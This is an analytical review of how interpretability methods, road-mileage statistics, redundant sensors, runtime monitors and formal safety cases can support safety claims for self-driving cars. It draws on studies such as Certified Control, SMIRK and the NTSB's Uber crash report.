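Editing the pictures avoids that confusion. The Purdue team had an AI image editor turn green lights red in 193 scenes, add a pedestrian in 145 and add a stop sign in 46, while keeping the route and past motion the same. In one example, the red light strongly changed a few features, and the driving model planned to stop instead of driving on. Not every edit worked as intended, and one added a stop sign in an odd place and deleted some parked cars.

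The researchers then amplified the features that had responded most to these edits, one at a time, and measured how strongly the model braked. If a feature becomes more active when a pedestrian appears, amplifying it should make the model brake harder. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61 per cent of the interventions, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one explains about 3 per cent of the variation in the other.

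Some features were much more dependable. Amplifying feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes tested. But the researchers found this feature by amplifying every active feature and ranking the results, not by predicting its effect from what activates it. Predictions based on ordinary recordings were also unreliable. For 270 features, the researchers checked whether a feature that is usually more active during braking also causes braking when amplified. The direction agreed for 57 per cent of them. When they made the same comparison for how sharply the path curves, the direction agreed for only 40 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

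Amplification can push a layer into states that no real street would produce, so some of these failures may be due more to the test than to the features. Even so, an engineer who knows what activates a feature in this model knows little about what the car will do when that feature is active.

In the last experiment, Gagvani and colleagues trained a small additional network, called an adapter, to correct the model's choice among its 50 paths. With the autoencoder's features as input, the adapter reduced the average distance between the chosen path and the one actually driven by 3.44 per cent. With the layer's raw activations as input, the reduction was 2.74 per cent, about 80 per cent of that achieved with the features. With an encoder of the same size trained from scratch together with the adapter, it was 2.86 per cent.

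The model's average error was about 1.40 metres, so the features reduced it by about 5 centimetres and the raw activations by about 4. The paper gives one result for each version, with no range over repeated training runs, so the one-centimetre difference could be partly due to chance.

All of these tests were open-loop. The model plans a path for each recorded frame, but the next frame comes from the original drive, whatever path the model chose. When a model controls the car, a slightly wrong path changes what the camera sees next, and errors can build up. The results therefore do not show whether either adapter would prevent a collision.

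### Features that never become active

Researchers who study language models have become more sceptical of sparse autoencoders. A simple linear classifier trained on the raw activations beat them in Google DeepMind's test on harmful messages, which led the company to give them lower priority in March 2025. Schwalbe uses the same kind of classifier to find heads. If a company knows what it wants to detect and has labelled examples, DeepMind's result is a good reason to train a classifier instead of searching a learned dictionary. The result matters less to someone looking for a problem that nobody has identified yet.

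A feature can also point in exactly the right direction but never become active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), an audit by an independent researcher, studied this in a tiny network that had to store 32 known properties of its input in 8 neurons. The network kept 22 of them. Bal trained autoencoders on the network's activations and matched each of the 22 properties to the feature with the most similar direction. Bal then presented each property alone to see whether the matched feature became active.

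In a well-trained autoencoder, all 22 properties had a close match, but 2 of the matched features (9 per cent) never became active. In a poorly trained one, 18 properties had a close match, and 3 of those features (17 per cent) never became active. The abstract's figure of up to 77 per cent, given for features that pass the usual standard for a match, comes from an earlier run of the poorly trained autoencoder and counts all 22 matches, most of which did not meet that standard.

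In the two-neuron layer, a feature can match a concept perfectly and still fail to detect it. Suppose a motorway tunnel produces the activations (−0.6, −0.8), exactly opposite to those for a person. A network can store the two as opposites if people and motorway tunnels rarely appear together. The autoencoder may learn only one direction for the pair, (0.6, 0.8). Bal says comparisons usually ignore signs, and such a comparison would rate this direction as a perfect match for tunnels. But the encoder's value for a tunnel is −1, which the maximum turns into 0, so a monitor that used this feature to detect tunnels would never respond to one.

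All five inactive features in Bal's final run came from opposite pairs of this kind. Suppressing them had no effect because they were already at zero. Pushing the activations backwards along each feature's direction brought out the missing property, and changed it at least 140 times as much as the other properties on average. A feature can therefore work well for steering a network but be useless for monitoring it, so the steering results from Purdue would not justify using those features as warning signals.

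Bal's tiny network is weak evidence of how often this happens in large models. He also examined a published autoencoder for GPT-2 with 83 concepts. Only 7 concepts had a reasonably close match among its features, even by a more lenient standard, and 1 of those 7 features never became active. With so few cases, the true rate could be far higher or lower.

Bal also describes earlier work on language models that found a related failure called feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. If this happened in a driving model, the feature for pedestrians might not respond to a person with an umbrella because a separate feature covered people with umbrellas. An engineer would see a convincing set of pedestrian images for the general feature and not know about the exception. According to that work,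 changing the size of the dictionary or the number of active features does not solve the problem.

### Explanations in a moving car

The best evidence that people can use internal explanations to predict what a real car will do comes from the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which does not use a sparse autoencoder. Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional developed it. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues) describes the system and appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in *Nature* in September 2026.

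CW-Net uses labelled concepts, such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". The researchers inserted a concept classifier into the middle of an existing trained planner and fed its output to the last part of the planner. They trained the modified planner on 130 million driving scenes to recognise the concepts and to imitate the original planner's decisions. The planner is not an end-to-end model in the sense used here, because it receives a list of objects from a separate perception module.

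*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a test in which the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed the cone was the reason, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

In the other, more dangerous case, the car always stopped for a cyclist, so the driver reasonably believed that the planner was accounting for the cyclist. The display indicated that it was not, and the driver became more careful. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency system had stopped the car. Tomov, a Motional engineer and co-author of the *Nature* paper, adds that the vehicle had detected the cyclist correctly. The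 fault was in how the planner used that information, so a test of the perception module would not have found it.

This case counts against the claim that looking inside a driving network never helps anyone judge its safety. The driver had seen the car behave correctly every time, and the explanation gave the driver a reason to doubt it. An engineer could also have found the fault in the vehicle's records, which presumably show which system applied the brakes, but would first have needed a reason to check them.

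The researchers also ran larger online studies with people with no special training, using situations recorded in Las Vegas. MIT News reports that the explanations significantly improved participants' predictions of what the car would do. Neither of the autoencoder studies directly measured whether explanations help people predict behaviour.

MIT News also says that the large training set allows CW-Net to identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. In the cone test, however, the planner was acting on a stopped vehicle that was not there, which shows that the display can describe the planner correctly but the road incorrectly. A driver would have to understand that difference to use the display well.

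The explanations apply to the planner with CW-Net installed, but the original planner could have different faults. Tomov says the two differed in driving performance by less than 1 per cent, but planners with the same average performance can still fail in different situations.

### Whether features predict behaviour better than neurons

The adapter experiment at Purdue is the only direct comparison between features and neurons in these driving studies, and it slightly favours features. However, it compares all the features with all the neurons, so it does not show whether a single feature is more informative to an engineer than a single neuron. The features cannot contain information that the neurons lack, because the encoder calculates them from the neurons' activations. If their advantage in that experiment is real, it must arise because a small network can learn from them more easily.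 DeepMind's comparison on harmful messages favoured neurons.

Features may still be easier to understand, and some in GTRS have plausible names. But a clear name is useful for safety only if it helps someone predict what the car will do, and the Purdue results suggest that names in that model often would not. So far, sparse autoencoders have not proved better than neurons for predicting how a driving model behaves. They have given engineers more directions to test, but engineers still need to test each one with real or edited images before anyone relies on its name.

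## Assessing the system from outside

A critic of interpretability can reply that if engineers have to test every named feature anyway, they could skip the names and test the vehicle. Examiners license human drivers without examining their brains, and people on the street mainly care whether the car hits them. A crash record includes planner and brake failures as well as perception failures, and it applies equally to a modular vehicle and an end-to-end model. Engineers can also add a second sensor or a separate safety check so that one network's mistake rarely leads to a crash, and if vehicle testing and these safeguards work well enough, they don't need to know what any neuron does.

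Jackson and colleagues call statistical testing the gold standard for many products because it is independent of the design process. They also see this independence as its greatest weakness, because testers cannot use the design's structure to support the safety claim or to aim tests at the design's weakest points.

### How many miles would be enough

Suppose a fleet has $r$ deaths per mile, which occur independently of one another. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without a death is then $e^{-rn}$. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the distance needed for 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below $r$:

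$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

The same formula gives the earlier bound for 3,000 camera frames. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it does better. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), calculates that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

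A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety in terms of deaths by test driving before release. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo reported 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and reached 200 million in February 2026. At the death rate of human drivers, 200 million miles would bring 2.2 deaths on average, with an 11 per cent chance of none. One company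 can therefore drive the required distance, but only after putting its cars on public roads, so Kalra and Paddock's conclusion still holds.

The comparison also depends on which deaths the benchmark counts. The national figure includes motorcyclists, whose death rate per mile is about 20 times the average. Leaving them out lowers the human rate and so increases the distance a fleet has to drive. The figure also counts deaths regardless of who caused the crash, so a fair count for the fleet must do the same.

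### What driving records show

Waymo's record on less severe crashes is good. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies by Kusano, who works for Waymo, and colleagues. The first covered 7.1 million driverless miles and found 80 per cent fewer crashes with any reported injury per mile than the human benchmark, and 55 per cent fewer crashes reported to the police. The second, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. Collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most, and single-vehicle injury crashes also fell significantly.

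Over 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, Waymo's cars also led to 88 per cent fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries than human drivers did. Compared with newer cars that had driver-assistance systems, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

These results are weak evidence about deaths. Human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so a fleet no safer than they are would have a 54 per cent chance of causing none. A large drop in injuries makes a drop in deaths plausible, but injuries could fall without deaths falling if a network handled everyday traffic well and occasionally failed to detect a person when the car was moving fast.

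Results for single crash types are also less certain than the totals, because each type includes fewer crashes. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, the 95 per cent margin of error on a crash rate is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ of the rate, where $x$ is the number of crashes. That is about 20 per cent for 100 crashes and 36 per cent for 30.

The insurance record comes from four cities with little snow, so it cannot show how the cars would drive in a snowy one. Software updates are another problem, and Jackson and colleagues argue that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence. This standard is strict, since most updates probably leave most behaviour unchanged, but the mileage does not show which behaviour has changed. If a company drove 30 million miles between major updates, each version would cover only about a tenth of the 275 million miles.

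Developers can test each new version in simulation instead. *TeraSim* (2025) ran about 6,000 simulated drives with the planner of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The planner crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. It received the true positions of all surrounding objects, so perception errors did not cause these crashes, and no one could have predicted them from an explanation of a perception network. For the same reason, the test did not measure how often a camera network would miss a person. Measuring that in simulation requires images realistic enough to make the network err as it would on real streets.

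### When two sensors miss the same person

Suppose one network uses a camera and another uses lidar, each misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either reports a person. The chance that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{camera misses}) \times P(\text{lidar misses, given that the camera misses})$$

If the errors are independent, the second factor is also 1 in 1,000, and together the networks miss 1 pedestrian in a million.

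Now suppose that both networks find everyone in ordinary conditions but miss 10 per cent of people in the worst 1 per cent of conditions, such as heavy rain at night. Each still misses 1 person in 1,000 overall. In the bad conditions, both miss the same person 1 per cent of the time, even if nothing else links their errors. Across all conditions, both miss the same person 1 time in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate given by the simple multiplication.

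A few thousand test cases can roughly show whether one network misses about 1 in 1,000 pedestrians. To show directly that the pair misses fewer than 1 in a million, engineers would need to test it on about 3 million randomly chosen pedestrians without both networks missing the same one. Assuming that the networks fail independently avoids nearly all of that testing, so the assumption needs good evidence. Different kinds of sensor help, because darkness affects a camera but not a laser. But if neither network's training data contains wheelchair users, both may miss the same person on a clear day. Jackson and colleagues warn that a second, different implementation adds less confidence than people often assume.

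Redundancy also increases false alarms if either network can trigger the brakes, because the car then brakes for the false detections of both. Requiring both networks to agree removes most false alarms, but a miss by either one then prevents braking.

Developers of driverless trains face the same problem. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, argue that single learned components cannot be made reliable enough for most safety-critical uses, so the design of the whole system has to compensate. They suggest, among other measures, taking a vote among dissimilar networks, comparing the output with maps, and using a conventional component to check a learned one.

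### A checker small enough to prove correct

Jackson and colleagues designed Certified Control, an arrangement of the last kind. They want a monitor to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions. An ordinary monitor cannot easily meet all three requirements, because it has to interpret the scene itself. For example, a monitor that brakes when at least 10 per cent of laser readings come from nearby would overlook a motorcycle that produces a smaller share, but a lower threshold would make the car brake for snow. Filtering out the snow would make the monitor too complicated to verify.

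They therefore leave the filtering to the main driving software. The monitor only checks the selected laser readings, which form a certificate. The sensor signs each reading digitally, so the software can leave readings out but cannot invent them. The monitor then checks three conditions:

- Every reading comes from at least the stopping distance away.
- The readings extend to all four edges of a rectangle that represents the cross-section of the lane.
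- No gap between neighbouring readings is larger than a set limit.

If the software mistakes a fallen branch for snow and removes the branch's readings, it leaves a gap, and the monitor rejects the certificate. The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. They altered the main software to ignore the cables, but the monitor still rejected the path the cables blocked. It accepted the path through the confetti.

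The monitor has 32 lines of code, and the software that prepares the certificate has 2,162, including 2,064 from general-purpose libraries. The libraries belong in the comparison because anyone verifying the software would have to verify them too. The researchers proved by hand that the monitor's code carries out the checks. They also used a solver to confirm, for up to 100 readings, that a certificate that passes the checks rules out any obstacle taller and wider than the permitted gaps.

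That guarantee has limits. The model car's scanner has 16 rows of beams, 2 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of about 73 centimetres at 21 metres. A person lying across the lane could fit between two rows. The monitor also cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. And the scheme assumes that the main software can justify its action with a logical argument, which an end-to-end model may be unable to do.

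Even so, Certified Control is the best example of the critic's alternative. Within its limits, it can guarantee a clear path whatever the neural networks do, so engineers do not need to explain individual neurons.

### A monitor that learns when the detector fails

Other monitors do not check the road at all, but predict from the conditions whether the detector is likely to be wrong. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built one that describes each camera image by the weather, the type of road, the time of day and measures such as brightness and contrast. It groups similar conditions around a typical example and learns a rule for each group, such as "in conditions like these, the detector is unreliable". An image belongs to a group to the degree

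$$\mu = \frac{1}{1 + d^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $d$ is its distance from the typical example and $\sigma$ describes how widely the group spreads. At $d = \sigma$, the degree is 0.5. The monitor never looks inside the detector, and it can continue learning when developers retrain the detector.

The monitor learned ten groups from 6,127 images of American roads and rated two of the groups unreliable. One consisted of dark images of city streets on clear nights, and the other consisted of images of city streets on overcast days. The researchers used the ratings to write an operational design domain that excludes those conditions. An assessor can read and question such a document, which is an advantage over a list of weights.

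The monitor was much worse at catching errors. The detector missed at least one object in about 41 per cent of new images from within the permitted conditions, and the monitor raised an alarm for only about 4 per cent of the images with a miss. About 11 images had a miss that could cause a collision with a stopped car, and the monitor caught none of these. An alarm that went off at random caught about 40 per cent, but it interrupted the system on 43 per cent of all images, compared with 3 per cent for the monitor. Salvi and colleagues claim that their monitor increases safety more than other monitors do, but their results show only that it interrupts the system less often.

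Their safety case for a car approaching a stopped vehicle has a different weakness. It counts every dangerous miss by the detector as a crash, which is far too pessimistic to support a safety claim. It puts the chance that the detector misses the vehicle in any one frame at 0.23 and assumes a stopped vehicle every 500 metres. At 40 km/h and 10 frames a second, this comes to about 18 dangerous misses an hour.

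According to the researchers, a crash requires 14 missed frames in a row. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the chance of 14 would be about 1 in 770 million. If a detector that misses the vehicle in one frame also misses it in every later frame, the chance remains 23 per cent. As with two sensors, the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether errors occur together, and the safety case contains no evidence about that.

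### A complete safety case for emergency braking

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full safety case for the pedestrian-recognition module of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator. When its radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then rejects images that differ too much from the training data. If the object passes both checks, the car brakes at full power.

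The permitted environment is very simple: a rural road in clear daylight, a maximum speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. Within it, the module must identify at least 93 per cent of pedestrians up to 80 metres away, miss no more than 7 per cent within 50 metres, and produce false detections in no more than 0.1 per cent of images.

Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on images of three simulated people and two simple shapes that were not in its training data.

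| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The network needed the cage to meet the limit on false detections, but the cage made it miss about 18 times as many pedestrians. More than 90 per cent of the additional misses involved the male road worker. The training data contained no road workers, so the cage probably rejected him because his clothes looked unusual. The cage does not re-evaluate objects it has rejected, so the system would not brake for him in later frames either. The overall rate of 3.2 per cent meets the requirement but does not show this pattern.

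With the cage, 2.3 per cent of five-frame sequences contained two or more misses. This meets the 3 per cent limit in the test report but not the 1 per cent limit in the requirement as first stated.

The team then tested the whole braking system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. The system began braking at the first opportunity every time and avoided a collision in 23 scenarios. In the other two, the person started too close for the car to stop. In 13 scenarios with simple shapes instead of pedestrians, the system correctly never braked. These are good results, but even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample, they would show only that the rate of failing to brake is below about 11 per cent.

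Borg and colleagues gathered their evidence by reviewing the requirements, checking the data, and testing the network and the whole system, without explaining any of the network's neurons. These outside methods also exposed a wrong cue. The network could not tell people from simple shapes until the team added cylinders to the training images, presumably because every object it had seen before then was a person.

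SMIRK therefore shows that a safety case can be complete in form without explaining neurons, but not that such a case would be enough on a real road. SMIRK also assumes an attentive driver. The team rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable, because the driver can brake, and sudden unnecessary braking as barely controllable. These ratings help to justify a design that brakes only when the radar, the network and the cage all agree, but a driverless car would have nobody to brake when the system misses a pedestrian.

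### Testing for conditions nobody has listed

Supporters of interpretability can reply that the specification premise limits outside testing too. SMIRK's engineers could list everything in their environment because the simulator contains only what a script puts there, but no such list would be complete for a real street.

The difficulty of listing every driving condition and defining terms such as "pedestrian" affects driving records least. A fleet meets unlisted conditions as it drives, and people can recognise a crash without defining "pedestrian". The problem with driving records is that deaths are rare and that cities and software change. Certified Control is also less affected, because it is easier to specify what counts as a clear path than what counts as a person.

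The problem is much worse for chosen scenarios and condition-based monitors. Testing every pair of listed conditions will not reveal a problem with umbrellas if nobody listed umbrellas. The monitor built by Salvi and colleagues would treat two streets alike if they had the same weather, brightness and contrast, even if one contained a person in a costume absent from the detector's training data. These methods share the main weakness of Schwalbe's concepts because they cover only what someone thought to name.

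Engineers who rely on the design of the whole system sometimes accept explanations too. Thomas and Conrad describe a German project on driverless trains whose safety argument combines redundancy, testing and monitoring with "sufficient understanding" of what causes the system's behaviour. A test team that wants to go beyond its own list needs new ideas, which could come from crash reports, recordings of real streets, or what the network has learned to respond to.

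## What explanations can contribute to a safety case

An explanation too incomplete to prove that a detector is safe can still be useful elsewhere in the safety case. Engineers could use it to find the cause of a failure, discover a hazard nobody had listed, challenge a claim about performance, or decide how far to trust other evidence. For each of these tasks, they could instead use a simpler method, such as reading the vehicle's logs or running another test.

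### Finding the cause of a failure

Engineers need to know the cause of a wrong output because the remedy depends on it. Abrecht and colleagues point out that very different conditions can lead to the same wrong output. A detector may miss a stop sign because someone has stuck a misleading pattern on it, or because the training data contained no sign of that design. Training on manipulated images may help with the pattern, but it won't teach the network the unfamiliar design. According to Abrecht's team, such causes are hard to trace because training produces the features that engineers used to design by hand, and because a great many neurons and non-linear functions lie between those features and the output.

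ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, says that explanations can help engineers analyse an incident if the system has recorded the input data needed to reproduce it. The report also warns that an explanation can be clear and coherent but still inaccurate or incomplete. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

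On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. This is the best-known case of an automated car failing to recognise a person. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the events from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

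The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact and first labelled her a vehicle. The label then switched between "vehicle" and "other", and changed to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before the impact. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore treated her as standing still or travelling along her current lane, and did not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

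The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but a feature meant to prevent false alarms delayed any response for a second. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, and the operator was looking at her phone. The Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

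The Board found these causes in the operator's behaviour, the company's procedures, the design assumptions and the way the software passed information from classification to path prediction. An analysis of neurons might have explained why the label kept changing, but the software could have handled unstable labels if it had kept the pedestrian's earlier positions. At a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, she would have moved about 4.5 metres between the first detection and the change to "bicycle". A tracker could have used that movement to predict her path without classifying her.

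A later case occurred in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The engineering firm Exponent, whose analysis appeared in January 2024 with a report by Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. The software had briefly detected her legs, which were only partly visible to a side camera, but had neither classified nor tracked them.

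Exponent found the causes in the collision detection, the tracking and the programmed response of pulling over. Looking inside the perception network might have shown why it failed to recognise legs sticking out from under a car. Engineers could also have suspected that the training data contained few such pictures, and tested that directly. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay in place after a similar collision, a remedy that did not require explaining any neuron.

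These cases are only weak evidence that causes inside a network rarely matter, because neither investigation relied on analysing neurons, and both could easily have missed such a cause. They do show that engineers can find serious, correctable causes without analysing neurons.

In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) tested automatic methods on failures whose cause they already knew. They added seven kinds of disturbance, such as fog, blur and changes in brightness, to the pictures from 1,996 recorded drives, then ran a model that outputs a driving path and short written reasons for it. In one scene, a change in brightness contributed to a path that deviated by 32 metres, while the written reasons stayed the same.

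They analysed such cases with SHAP, a method that ranks features by how much they contribute to a result. In that scene, SHAP ranked the brightness change only eighth. It placed the true disturbance among the top five features in 52.9 per cent of similar failures with unchanged written reasons. A separate attempt to identify the cause from signals later in the process was right in 30.4 per cent of cases, while always guessing the most common cause would have been right in 30.8 per cent. These results suggest that investigators should reproduce a failure before accepting an automatic explanation of a crash. They do not show whether neuron analysis would do better, because none of these methods examined single neurons.

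### Discovering a hazard nobody had listed

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, uses a chain of causes like the one in ISO 21448, but includes faults as well as insufficiencies. According to Priyadershi and colleagues, a developer's safety analysis must identify the errors, faults and insufficiencies. They argue that SHAP cannot supply such a chain, however well it works, because a ranking does not show which causes lead to which effects. They recommend structural causal models, which are graphs with arrows from causes to effects that can also predict what would happen if someone changed one variable.

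To compare methods, they derived criteria from ISO/PAS 8800 and three other publications and gave each method two points for meeting a criterion and one for partly meeting it. Hazard identification had four criteria:

- a directed chain from a condition to hazardous behaviour
- a measure of the size of the effect
- control for other variables that could explain the link
- a list of triggering conditions

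Structural causal models scored 8 out of 8, and the best method of any other kind scored 3. But the researchers did the scoring themselves, and a method could earn full marks for producing the right kind of output even if the output was wrong. The result also depends on reading "causal" in the standards strictly, as a claim about what happens when someone intervenes. The researchers acknowledge that other readings would favour causal models less.

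The experiment by Priyadershi and colleagues shows why an output of the right kind must also be correct. The fitted graph linked only three of the seven disturbances to changes in the driving path at the strictest statistical threshold, and four at a looser one. Comparing the paths with and without each disturbance revealed an effect for all seven. This comparison is a controlled experiment, because the researchers added the disturbances to the same recordings themselves. It is therefore good evidence of cause and effect even without a graph, although they treat it as correlational.

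The researchers had also chosen all seven disturbances in advance, so none of these methods could have discovered an eighth. Engineers need another way to find new conditions to test. One possibility is a heat map, which shows how strongly each pixel of a picture affects the result. *Playing it safe with machine learning*, an overview from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a network that distinguishes polar bears from grizzlies by the amount of snow, much like the example of the huskies and wolves. An engineer who noticed this on a heat map would know to test the network on a grizzly in snow, just as the kerb neuron suggested testing people in mid-lane.

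Partial explanations are well suited to identifying hazards, because one confirmed failure is enough to add a hazard to the list. Fraunhofer IKS considers heat maps and other visualisations inadequate for a complete safety argument, but useful for developing networks and for analysing errors that developers cannot rule out. Partial explanations can also miss hazards that are easy to find by other means. In Tempe, the system's design did not account for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing, and someone reviewing the design assumptions could have noticed this without examining the network.

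Engineers can also use neurons to find unfamiliar situations, even when nobody knows what the neurons mean. Fraunhofer IKS describes monitors that record which neurons are active while a system runs and compare the pattern with those from training. A large difference may indicate an object that the network has not learned. Engineers could then check whether the flagged frames show a new hazard.

### Evidence against a performance claim

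A manufacturer might claim that a detector finds enough half-hidden pedestrians because it passed a test with such people in it. The claim depends on an inference from the test result to performance on the road, which Burton and colleagues write out. In slightly simplified form, it is

$$E(s) > t \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(G(i, M(i))\big) > p$$

for every input $i$ that meets the assumptions $A$. Here $s$ is the set of test images, $E(s)$ is the measurement, such as the share of tests passed, and $t$ is its target. On the right, $p$ is the required probability that the output has the safety property $G$.

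Passing the test establishes only the left-hand side. Burton and colleagues say that a safety case also needs a *confidence argument*, which gives reasons to believe that the left-hand side implies the right. It must show that the images can reveal the faults that matter, that they represent the conditions of use, and that the measurement is related to actual performance. It must also show that the result extends to other inputs, even when some causes of failure are unknown.

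Burton and colleagues examined their requirement for partly hidden pedestrians, which developers would usually test on images that include such people. They trained SqueezeNet, a small image network, on the CityPersons street scenes and used a visualisation method to find feature maps (the grids of activations called channels earlier) that responded to the lower part of the body. They then covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich and compared the activations with those for the original pictures.

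They counted a map as active if its average value was higher in the lower part of the pedestrian's box than over the whole picture. The ten maps they list were active for 80 to 85 per cent of the uncovered pedestrians, but only 5 to 25 per cent of the covered ones.

Some of the ten appear to be duplicates. SqueezeNet has layers that join the outputs of two others, so map 72 of one layer reappears as map 264 of the joined layer. As expected, both entries have the same figure for uncovered pedestrians, 84.63 per cent. For covered pedestrians, however, one has 5 per cent and the other 25 per cent, and the paper does not explain the difference. The drop is large in every row, but this discrepancy makes the exact figures less reliable.

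Burton and colleagues treat the result as counter-evidence to the confidence argument. The network had learned features for particular body parts, so its performance may depend on which half of a person is hidden. A test that counts only misses and false alarms among partly hidden people does not show what caused each error, and the network could do well overall and still have a weakness.

Suppose a test set contains 900 people with one side of the body hidden and 100 with their legs hidden. If the detector misses 18 of the 900 and 40 of the 100, its overall miss rate is 5.8 per cent. On a street lined with parked cars, where nearly all half-hidden people have hidden legs, the rate could approach 40 per cent.

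The experiment did not show that SqueezeNet has this weakness. Burton and colleagues mention an "undue focus" on the lower body, but they do not report how many people the detector missed after they covered the legs. In their example picture, the detector still found the woman whose lower half was covered. A feature map for legs should be inactive when the legs are hidden, but other maps may respond to the head and shoulders.

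Covering part of a picture also removes edges and textures, which could affect many feature maps unrelated to legs. A better experiment would cover people's upper bodies in one set of pictures and their legs in another, then compare the miss rates. Engineers could do this without looking inside the network, but the feature maps give them a reason to run the experiment. If the miss rates differed greatly, the safety case would need separate requirements for each kind of occlusion.

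### Raising or lowering confidence in other evidence

The feature maps lowered confidence in a test. Explanations can also raise it, but usually by less. Suppose engineers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a detector depends too heavily on legs. An analysis of its feature maps would reveal this dependence half the time if it existed, and would raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time if it did not. If the analysis reports a problem, the chance that the dependence exists rises to

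$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 56\%$$

If the analysis finds nothing, the chance that the network has the problem falls only from 20 to about 12 per cent. These numbers are invented, but whenever a search often misses the problem and seldom raises a false alarm, a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one.

The technical report adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, which is written for safety engineers, also warns that understanding a network's middle layers is not enough to justify a claim that the network behaves safely, because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate the explanation. This amounts to the composition premise. The report still recommends a formal, documented evaluation of how interpretable a model is, even if nobody can explain it fully.

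Explanations could be more valuable when the alternative is a test that needs a very large amount of data. As the example of two sensors showed, directly testing that a camera network and a lidar network rarely miss the same person could require millions of pedestrians. The technical report allows developers to argue analytically that redundant networks do not share causes of failure. This argument draws on explanations of the networks, and developers support it with verification and simulation. If both networks depended on visible legs, a parked car hiding a pedestrian's legs could cause both to miss that person, and the assumption of independent errors would be wrong. If they depended on different cues, the assumption would be more plausible, although the networks could still share another weakness.

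Retraining can also make existing evidence unreliable. In ordinary software, engineers usually design safety measures that don't interfere with one another, so they can test each one separately. According to the technical report, this doesn't work for learned models, because data added to reduce one risk can affect the measures against others. A detector retrained on people whose legs are hidden might get worse at recognising cyclists. Comparing feature maps from before and after retraining could suggest which tests to repeat first, but unchanged maps would not justify skipping the others.

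Evidence from inside a network needs its own confidence argument. Burton and colleagues applied their questions to a verification method that searches a region around a chosen image for any change that would produce a wrong classification. The search is exhaustive within that region, but the result depends heavily on which images the engineers choose. The method also assumes that certain features in the hidden layers are relevant, and it is unclear how its results relate to performance on the road.

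### What the standards ask for

An annex to ISO/PAS 8800 lists explainability as a safety-related property of AI, according to Priyadershi and colleagues. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that the specification recommends deriving safety requirements from such properties, among other sources. These include the system's intended functions, the definition of its possible inputs, safety analyses and insufficiencies found during operation. A developer could therefore require explainability, but would still have to decide what kind of explanation the safety case needs.

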